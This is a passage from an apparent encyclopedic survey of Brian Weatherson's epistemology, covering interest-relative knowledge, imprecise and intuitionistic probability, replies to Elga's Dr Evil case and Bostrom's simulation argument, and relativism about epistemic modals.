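McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, considers a milder alternative that keeps some of the link between knowledge and action. On this view, anything a person knows is well enough supported to be a reason for acting, but knowledge doesn't vary with the stakes. One defence is that something else in the situation can defeat the reason, so Anisa could know the date but be unable to use it as a reason for playing blue. This avoids the strange claim that the game takes away her knowledge, but it still needs an account of what defeats the reason when so little is at stake.

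### Long odds and low stakes

Earlier defenders of interest-relative knowledge, including John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, said that people lose knowledge when the stakes are high. Weatherson thinks the odds matter instead. Suppose a safe option is worth *S*. A risky one is worth *S* + *G* if some claim *p* is true and *S* − *L* if it is false. The risk has the higher expected value when the probability of *p* times *G* is greater than the probability that *p* is false times *L*. Rearranged, that gives:

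Pr(*p*) / (1 − Pr(*p*)) > *L* / *G*

The left side is the odds that *p* is true. If they aren't high enough, the person shouldn't take the risk and, according to Weatherson, doesn't know *p*. Either a huge possible loss or a tiny possible gain can have this effect. Anisa has $50 to lose by choosing Blue-True over Red-True and nothing to gain, so no credence below 1 is enough.

Another of his characters, Darja, can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination. She remembers it from a reliable book, but she may look it up on Google first. If she would pay ten cents to avoid looking it up, then answering from memory leaves her ten cents better off than checking if she is right and $49.90 worse off if she is wrong, so she needs odds of 499 to 1 that she is right. A credence of 0.99 gives odds of only 99 to 1, so she should check, and she doesn't know the date. If she would pay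 a dollar to avoid looking it up, she would need odds of 49 to 1, and the same credence would be enough.

A high-stakes choice need not involve long odds. Someone who risks $100,000 to gain $50,000 needs odds of only 2 to 1 if every dollar matters equally. Weatherson points out that this is seldom true of large sums, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. High-stakes choices therefore almost always involve long odds, which may be why earlier writers concentrated on the stakes.

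Purely theoretical questions can have the same effect. Someone trying to work out exactly how probable it is that Agincourt was fought in 1415 can't take the date for granted, because then the answer would be 1. Weatherson concludes that they don't know the date while they are working on this question. He says the same of a philosopher who, like Descartes, asks how good the evidence is for everything. In both cases, the knowledge comes back afterwards.

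### How the view changed

In 2002 Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued that practical interests affect whether a person's belief is justified. Weatherson replied in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (2005) that interests affect whether the person has the belief at all.

He adapts an example of theirs. Harry and Louise are running for a train and hear another passenger say that it is a local, the kind they need. Each should have a credence of about 0.9 that the passenger is right. If the train is an express, Louise will get home a few minutes late, which hardly matters to her, but Harry will miss the start of his daughter's soccer game. So Louise should get on, but Harry should wait. Weatherson thinks that the same credence amounts to a belief for Louise but not for Harry. The theory of justification doesn't have to change, because both have exactly the credence that their evidence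 supports.

His condition for believing *p* was:

Bel(*p*) ↔ for all *A*, *B* and *q*: (*A* ≥ *B* given *q*) ↔ (*A* ≥ *B* given *p* ∧ *q*)

Here "*A* ≥ *B* given *q*" means that the person thinks option *A* is at least as good as option *B*, assuming *q* is true. Roughly, someone believes *p* if assuming it changes none of their preferences. The options have to be live, meaning the person can take them, and salient, meaning the person takes them seriously. Any claim that stands in for *q* must be consistent with *p* and made up of claims that the person is either considering now or would take seriously and that could change their choices.

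Without these limits, hardly anyone would count as believing anything. For example, a bet might cost a penny if a statue doesn't wave and bring eternal life in paradise if it does. The bet is worth taking, because quantum effects could just conceivably make the statue wave, but it isn't worth taking on the assumption that the statue won't wave. The condition would then imply that people don't believe that statues won't wave at them. The limits exclude this bet because nobody really has it available.

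The condition also needed a fix for claims that are irrelevant to people's choices. Whether Julius Caesar had breakfast before crossing the Rubicon makes no difference to anyone's choices now, so the condition would count people as believing both that he did and that he didn't. Weatherson added clauses that, among other things, require a credence above one half for belief.

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder found a problem with this repair. Suppose someone is about to roll a die, and none of their decisions depends on the result. Their credence that it will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4 is two-thirds, so on the old theory they can count as believing that it will. Weatherson (2024) accepts the objection in chapter 3 of the book, *Belief*. He now holds that to believe a claim, a person must be disposed to take it as given in at least one possible decision. They must also give the same answer, for the same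 reasons, to every question that currently interests them, whether or not they are told to assume the claim.

He also now thinks that what a person believes need not depend on their interests. A stubborn man might navigate by his Melbourne street directory even on a hike, where it is nearly useless. The man believes what the directory shows, though he shouldn't rely on it there. His interests still affect what he ought to believe.

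Under Weatherson's 2024 test, a person knows something only if it is a proper starting point for what they are trying to find out. In his older work, he asked whether relying on a claim would produce the wrong answer, but a bad starting point can also lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. He credits the idea that rational inquiry begins with knowledge to the Nyāya philosophers of classical India. Vātsyāyana, who wrote a commentary on the school's founding text in the fifth century, argued against sceptics that people can achieve their aims only by knowing how, so practical life would be impossible without knowledge. Weatherson takes this account from a modern history by Peter Adamson and Jonardon Ganeri.

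By 2024 he held that rational belief and evidence are interest-relative too, though not in the same way as knowledge. Someone who is irrationally mistaken about the choice they face can have a rational, true belief that isn't knowledge. His view of evidence changed more. In 2005 he wanted an account of evidence that left interests out, but the Parveen case persuaded him that there isn't one. This complicates the theory, because the odds formula uses probabilities that depend on the evidence. If the evidence also changes with a person's interests, the formula can't be used to predict precisely when they will lose knowledge.

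The theory is also hard to reconcile with Change Evidentialism, the claim in *Normative Externalism* that a rational attitude can stay as it is until the evidence changes. When the game starts, Anisa should stop believing that the battle took place on that date, although she has learned nothing new about the battle. One way to reconcile them is to apply Change Evidentialism only to her credence, which can stay at 0.99.

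### Two doubts about expected utility

The older theory assumed that people deciding what to do look for the option with the highest expected utility. Weatherson now doubts this, partly because of game theory. In *Belief*, a Boston Red Sox fan named Sully can take one of two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year. The other pays $60 if this year's winner is the same team as in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he takes the second bet. It pays more if they win, and neither bet pays anything if they lose.

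Game theorists call this weak dominance, since the $60 bet might do better and can't do worse. Sully doesn't need any probabilities to choose it. His friend Mack worries that the 2004 win might have been in 2005, decides 2004 is very likely, and chooses the same bet by weighing the chances. Weatherson thinks these are two different kinds of reasoning, and that Sully's isn't a rough version of Mack's.

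Expected utility and weak dominance can also give different advice. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that it always lands heads is 0, though this could happen. A free ticket that pays out only in that case has an expected value of 0, but weak dominance favours taking it. Weatherson concludes that expected utility isn't the whole theory of rational choice, and that even a probability of 1 isn't always enough for belief. He uses weak dominance to explain Anisa's case. She knows that Red-True will do at least as well as any other play, but she doesn't know this about Blue-True.

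His other doubt comes from a supermarket example. David wants a can of chickpeas and can reach two equally easily. Each has the same tiny chance *e* of being past its date. If a good can is worth *h* and an expired one *l*, each choice is worth (1 − *e*)*h* + *el*. On the assumption that the first can is good, taking it is worth *h*, which is slightly more than taking the second. The assumption turns a tie into a preference, so the old theory implied that David doesn't know that the first can is in date or, by the same reasoning, that the second is.

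In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) answers that a rational shopper need not maximise expected utility. Shoppers do better in the long run with a policy of picking any can that isn't obviously defective. David is asking which can to take, not which has the highest expected utility, so he can take for granted that both are in date.

This does not excuse Anisa for just picking, because she can see at once that the red sentence is safer, whereas comparing cans takes more trouble than it could save. The theory will be harder to apply when a small difference takes a little effort to notice.

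### Losing knowledge to a bet

The most common objection is that knowledge doesn't come and go like this. Crispin Wright complains that the view allows "ugly conjunctions", such as that someone didn't know a thing on Monday but knew it on Tuesday with the same evidence, because less depended on it by then. In *Changes* (2024), Weatherson accepts that such statements can be true. His main reply, taken from Nilanjan Das, is that other theories of knowledge have similar consequences.

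He imagines Charlotte, who reads in a history book that in July 1914 a French court acquitted Henriette Caillaux of murdering a newspaper editor. In one version, the shop where she bought the book also had a copy from a faulty first printing, which said Caillaux was convicted. Charlotte bought the correct copy only because she saw it first. Many philosophers would say she was too lucky to know about the acquittal. In another version, she does know, because she hates paper books and reads only on a Kindle, where the error never appeared. So her taste in books affects what she knows, even on a theory that never mentions interests.

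An opponent can reply that Charlotte's taste matters because it affects how easily she could have been misled, whereas the offer of a bet doesn't make Anisa's history book any less reliable. Weatherson's third version of the case is a better parallel. In it, Charlotte believes both that Caillaux was acquitted and that she wasn't, and this inconsistency stops her from knowing that Caillaux was acquitted, however good her source. He thinks a dangerous bet prevents knowledge in the same way, because someone facing it couldn't keep the belief without being irrational or incoherent.

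Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, agree with Weatherson's side that practical concerns can raise or lower the bar for believing something, but explain this slightly differently. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can allow more than one attitude. The paper appeared in *Philosophers' Imprint*, which Weatherson helps to edit.

Friedman (2026), in *how do interests matter?*, a draft for a *Philosophical Studies* symposium on the book, raises an internal problem for the theory. She finds the odds formula clear but thinks that Weatherson's other examples don't fit it. In a case from Jessica Brown, a surgeon should look at the chart before operating even though, Weatherson agrees, she knows that she has to remove the patient's left kidney. He argues that people can have good reasons to inquire into what they already know, and to set some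 of their knowledge aside while doing so. The surgeon may want a belief that she would have given up if it were false.

But looking at the chart is easy and removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster, so the formula seems to imply that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney to remove. Darja should also check before answering, and Weatherson says that she doesn't know the date. Friedman asks how the two cases differ. Friedman allows that the formula might give the right result if the surgeon were certain, but Weatherson doesn't describe the surgeon that way.

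Friedman also finds the theoretical cases unclear. Anisa stops knowing the date of Agincourt when she wonders whether her history book is right about the battle, but Florian apparently still knows what his coffee weighs when he wonders whether his excellent scale is accurate. Anisa's case also provides no gain or loss to put into the formula, since just asking the question takes away her knowledge.

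This is a more serious problem for Weatherson than Wright's complaint, because it doesn't depend on finding his view strange. If the surgeon can know which kidney to remove and still have good reason not to rely on that knowledge, an orthodox theorist can say the same about Anisa and the date. Weatherson can answer that Anisa's premise might be false in a way that matters to her inquiry, while the surgeon has some other reason to check. Weatherson then needs a way to tell the two cases apart without already assuming who knows what.

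## Probability without precise numbers, and the meaning of "might"

Weatherson has been wary of false precision since at least his doctoral thesis at Monash, "On Uncertainty" (1998). In its abstract, he agrees with Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that probability is reasonable degree of belief. In later papers he argues that this degree of belief often isn't a single number.

*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that Weatherson takes from Keynes and the economist Frank Knight. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign a particular probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls the roulette result risky and the attack uncertain, with many degrees in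 between.

A result can be risky even when a roulette player doesn't know its objective chance. If she looks away as the ball lands, the chance that it is in slot 18 is then either 0 or 1, and she doesn't know which. Her credence should still be 1/37.

### Sets of probabilities and a weaker logic

Weatherson represents a person's uncertainty with imprecise credences, which are sets of probability functions rather than single ones. Each function obeys the ordinary rules of probability and gives every claim a number, but different functions can give the same claim different numbers. They all give the same number for a roulette result, but for a claim about the price of copper in twenty years, one of Keynes's examples, the numbers might range from 0.2 to 0.7.

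One claim is more probable than another only if every function in the set assigns it a higher probability. The copper claim is therefore neither more nor less probable than heads on a fair coin, and it isn't equally probable either. When the person learns something, they update every function in the set.

In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), Weatherson had explored another option, which keeps one number per claim. Someone with no evidence about a claim *p* may want a low credence in both *p* and not-*p*. Standard theory forbids this, because the two must add up to 1. Some critics, such as Glenn Shafer, respond by giving up the rule that the probabilities of incompatible claims add. Weatherson keeps that rule and changes the logic. His four conditions are:

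1. A logical falsehood has probability 0.
2. A logical truth has probability 1.
3. If *A* entails *B*, then Pr(*A*) ≤ Pr(*B*).
4. Pr(*A*) + Pr(*B*) = Pr(*A* or *B*) + Pr(*A* and *B*).

In classical logic, "*p* or not-*p*" is a logical truth and "*p* and not-*p*" is a logical falsehood, so by the fourth condition Pr(*p*) + Pr(not-*p*) = 1. Intuitionistic logic ties truth to proof and doesn't treat "*p* or not-*p*" as a logical truth, so the same four conditions allow its probability to be less than 1.

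Betting shows why someone might want this. Weatherson considers bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. Each pays a dollar, plus interest for the wait, but only if people find out that the bettor was right. Suppose, for any such *p*, that a gambler expects the following:

| What people find out | Probability | Bet on *p* pays | Bet on not-*p* pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.35 | $1 | $0 |
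| not-*p* | 0.25 | $0 | $1 |
| Neither, ever | 0.40 | $0 | $0 |

The bets are worth 35 cents and 25 cents. A bet on "*p* or not-*p*" pays only if one of the other two does, so it is worth 60 cents. The fourth condition still holds, since 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 + 0.

Weatherson also adapts the Dutch Book argument, which is meant to show that people whose credences break the rules of probability will value bets inconsistently. A bet on *A* and a bet on *B* together pay the same as a bet on "*A* or *B*" and a bet on "*A* and *B*" together. Each pair pays nothing if people establish neither *A* nor *B*, $1 if they establish one, and $2 if they establish both. Anyone who breaks the fourth condition still values the two pairs differently. Weatherson proves that credences avoid all such inconsistencies exactly when they meet the four conditions under intuitionistic logic. He admits that the proof unrealistically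 assumes that a person values a collection of bets at the sum of their separate values.

This is a good account of what to pay for bets that may never be settled, but it is less convincing as an account of belief. The gambler's prices combine doubt about *p* with doubt about whether anyone will find out. Someone could be certain that *p* or not-*p* is true and still pay only 60 cents for the two bets together. Weatherson sympathises with readers who dislike the theory's motivation. He addresses the theory mainly to critics of standard probability who already tie truth to evidence, and argues that they have more reason to give up classical logic than the addition rule.

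Weatherson's definition also allows for other logics. Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, considers supervaluationism, a logic that some philosophers apply to vague language. He argues that betting arguments don't support Weatherson's version of probability for this logic, and that the right alternative depends on how the bets are set up.

### Dr Evil's duplicate

An indifference principle tells people to divide their credence equally between possibilities when they have no reason to favour one. Weatherson objects to such principles in general because they treat uncertainty as if it were risk. His 2005 paper is about Adam Elga's unusually careful version.

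In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. He receives a message, which he knows to be true, that someone has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, and his captors will torture him if he doesn't surrender. Elga thinks Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and so should surrender if his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

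Elga's principle applies only to people or times in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. It doesn't require anyone to give equal credence to living an ordinary life and being a brain in a vat, because those possibilities belong to different possible worlds.

Elga argues for it with a simpler case. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Elga thinks Al's credence in heads should be 10% when he wakes up, and should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. The controversial step is that it should also be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

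"Heads and Al" must be a ninth as probable as "tails and Al" and a ninth as probable as "tails and duplicate", so the two tails possibilities are equally probable, at 0.45 each. "Heads and Al" then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate". So Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

Elga defends the controversial step by imagining that the researchers let only one of them wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

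Weatherson rejects this. Al now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so if it is uncertain who he is, the result of the toss becomes uncertain too. Weatherson compares this to a case in which Mack rolls a fair die to choose his horse in a six-horse race. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Before she heard him, her credence that it landed on 2 was exactly 1/6. Now it should match her credence that horse 2 won, which might be anything from 0.05 to 0.4. Her lack of a reason to raise or lower her original number isn't a reason to keep it.

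Weatherson can still treat Al and the duplicate alike by letting Al's credence that he is Al and his credence that he is the duplicate both range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. So Elga needs a reason to require that each credence be exactly one half.

Weatherson also thinks that Elga's principle leads to paradoxes. In one, Dr Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and tells them the same story. He then rolls once for both, doubling the number of duplicates each time until he gets a 6. Someone hearing the story could reason that his chance of torture is 1/6, the chance that the next roll is a 6. But if there is one Odysseus in total, he will be tortured; if there are three, two will be; and if there are seven, four will be. If the listener gives equal credence to being each of them,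 torture is more than 50% likely however many there turn out to be.

To avoid the contradiction, a defender of Elga's principle has to reject the assumption that if something is more than 50% likely on every possible total, it must be more than 50% likely overall. Weatherson finds that assumption more plausible than Elga's principle, though he doesn't think this settles the matter.

His alternative has a practical drawback, which is that it may not settle what Dr Evil should do. Suppose surrendering is the better choice if he is at least 30% likely to be the duplicate. On Elga's answer of 50%, he should surrender, but a range from 20% to 80% leaves the choice open because it includes values on both sides of 30%. Weatherson accepts that ignorance about who one is gives "little or no guidance".

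### Are you a Sim?

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument needs a similar principle for people whose experiences differ. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, starts with the proportion of human-like minds that are simulated. Let *s* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to simulate their ancestors in detail, *i* the fraction of those that are interested in doing so, and *N* the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the history it copies, the simulated proportion is

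*siN* / (*siN* + 1).

If 1% survive, and 1% of the survivors are interested and run a million simulations each, then *siN* is 100 and about 99% of human-like minds are simulated. Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous, so he concludes that either *s* or *i* is close to 0, or almost all minds like ours are simulated.

Bostrom then adds a principle about credence. If someone knows that a fraction *x* of human-like minds are simulated, and has no information about whether their experiences are more typical of simulated or biological minds, their credence that they are simulated should be *x*. He compares this to a sequence of "junk" DNA with no known effects. If *x*% of people have the sequence, someone who hasn't been tested should be *x*% confident of having it. He also notes that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins.

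In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson accepts for the sake of argument that simulated people will vastly outnumber humans, but rejects this last step. He calls a conscious simulated person a Sim and imagines a perfectly rational woman called Rat. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does, so her credences can't always match the proportions.

It isn't enough to limit the principle to features that Rat doesn't know whether she has. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had an experience just like that or a Sim who hasn't. Almost nobody has had such an experience, so there are about as many sumans as Sims. If over 90% of people are Sims, the principle gives Rat a credence above 0.9 that she is a Sim and above 0.85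 that she is a suman. She must then be at least 75% confident that she is both. But a Sim is a suman only if she hasn't had the experience, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that last night's accident never happened.

The obvious reply is that Rat's memory is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is a Sim. Weatherson asks what justifies treating the two categories differently. "Suman" is an artificial category, like Goodman's "grue", but he thinks this counts against Bostrom, because evidence usually supports conclusions about natural categories better than conclusions about artificial ones. Seeing emeralds gives us good reason to think all emeralds are green, but little reason to think they are all grue.

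Bostrom could instead apply the principle to Rat's credences before she had any evidence, but he would then have to show that none of her later evidence bears on whether she is a Sim. Weatherson thinks that even if we have no reason to believe her evidence favours either side, it doesn't follow that we have reason to believe it favours neither. He raises the same objection to Elga's treatment of the coin.

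He also questions whether humans and Sims have the same evidence. On some theories, seeing a dagger gives a person different evidence from seeming to see one, even if they can't tell the difference. In the blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), he says that he can simply see that he is material. A Sim couldn't tell that it wasn't material, but it doesn't follow that he can't tell that he is. Similarly, someone who has had four martinis may not notice how much their abilities have declined since the second, but after two they could still tell that it was safe to walk down the stairs. When commenters complained that he was assuming he wasn't simulated, he answered that the assumption would be unfair against a general sceptic but is fair against Bostrom, who starts from ordinary beliefs about the world.

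Weatherson found Bostrom's paper through a chain of blog links, and he suggests his reply was probably the first philosophy paper to come out of a blog entry.

Bostrom published a reply, which he summarises in *The Simulation Argument*, his web page on the debate. He says that Weatherson misinterprets the indifference principle, gives no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and ignores the arguments for it in the original paper. He also points out that he doesn't claim that most human-like minds are simulated, only that at least one of his three possibilities is true.

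Bostrom is right that *Are You a Sim?* doesn't discuss the DNA example, but Weatherson can reply that the example is convincing because we know enough biology to expect such a sequence to make no difference to people's experiences, and we know much less about what simulated lives would be like. The betting argument is also inconclusive. It shows which policy would produce the most winners, but if Weatherson is right about evidence, humans know something that the Sims don't. The weakest part of his case is the claim that he can simply see that he is material, because it depends on a disputed theory of evidence. Even if that claim fails, Bostrom still has to explain why Rat's ordinary evidence is irrelevant.

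Weatherson concludes only that people can be confident that they are human without being irrational, not that they must be confident.

### Where Professor Granger might be

Someone who can't put a number on how likely something is can still say that it might be true. "Might" in this sense is an epistemic modal, a word for what is possible given some body of knowledge. *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005), by Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson, discusses whose knowledge matters.

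They begin with an example about Myles, a celebrity reporter in Cleveland. A news anchor asks him where Professor Granger is, and he replies that nobody there knows, but that "she might be in Prague". Granger is watching from the South Pacific and knows that she isn't in Prague.

According to contextualism, the speaker's situation determines whose knowledge counts. In a simple version, Myles's remark is true if, for all the relevant group knows, Granger is in Prague. If the group is Myles and his colleagues, he is right. But Granger would naturally say that he is wrong, and she couldn't truthfully say "I might be in Prague." If the group includes Granger, Myles's remark is false, but then it is hard to see why he was entitled to make it, since he had no idea what she knew.

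Weatherson and colleagues conclude that no contextualist theory can explain all the judgments people naturally make about such remarks. They prefer relativism, on which the truth of a particular remark also depends on who is assessing it. On this view, what Myles said is true relative to his situation but false relative to Granger's, so he was entitled to say it and she is entitled to reject it.

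Relativists think that a single remark, made once by one person, can be true for one assessor and false for another. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial one that "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. John MacFarlane reached much the same view independently. He says he showed the three an early version of his paper while they were writing theirs.

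Weatherson and Egan later edited *Epistemic Modality* (2011), a collection of essays on the subject. In the introduction, they start from the simple idea that something is epistemically possible if we don't know that it is false, and explain the problems with it. They also distinguish this kind of possibility from what could really have been the case. If nobody knows whether it rained in Seattle yesterday, both answers are epistemically possible, though only one is true.

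Kai von Fintel and Thony Gillies defend a more flexible contextualism, which MacFarlane (2010), in *Epistemic Modals*, calls "cloudy contextualism". They think a remark like Myles's can put forward several claims at once, about what he knows and what larger groups know, without settling which he means. On their view, he needs good grounds for only one of these claims, and a listener can reject another. They also deny that speakers always have to take such remarks back when corrected. If Granger phoned in to correct him, Myles could reply that he never said she was in Prague, only that she might be. Relativists find that reply harder to explain, because Myles now shares Granger's information and his earlier remark should be false relative to his new situation. The contextualists have to explain how listeners know which claim to respond to.

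The case for relativism also depends on what ordinary speakers would say, which Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin tested in *Epistemic modals and context* (2014). They found that people who knew more than the speaker often didn't judge a "might" claim false, even when they thought it appropriate for the speaker to take it back. This weakens the original argument, which treats Granger's rejection of the remark as a judgment that it is false. Egan has continued to defend a form of relativism with Bob Beddor, and the two have run their own experiments.

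Weatherson's later papers extend and limit the proposal. In "Attitudes and Relativism" (2008), he defended relativists against objections based on how people report what others know and believe, but argued that moral words are neither relative nor context-dependent. In "Conditionals and Indexical Relativism" (2009), he applied a version of relativism to "if" sentences. In this version, the assessor's situation helps determine which claim the speaker made, not just whether a fixed claim is true.

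Hawthorne had turned against relativism and, with Herman Cappelen, written a book attacking it. Weatherson responded in 2011 with "No Royal Road to Relativism". In a 2017 survey of the debate, he and Patrick Shirreff asked whether a more sophisticated contextualism could avoid the problems that disagreement and retraction raise for simpler versions.
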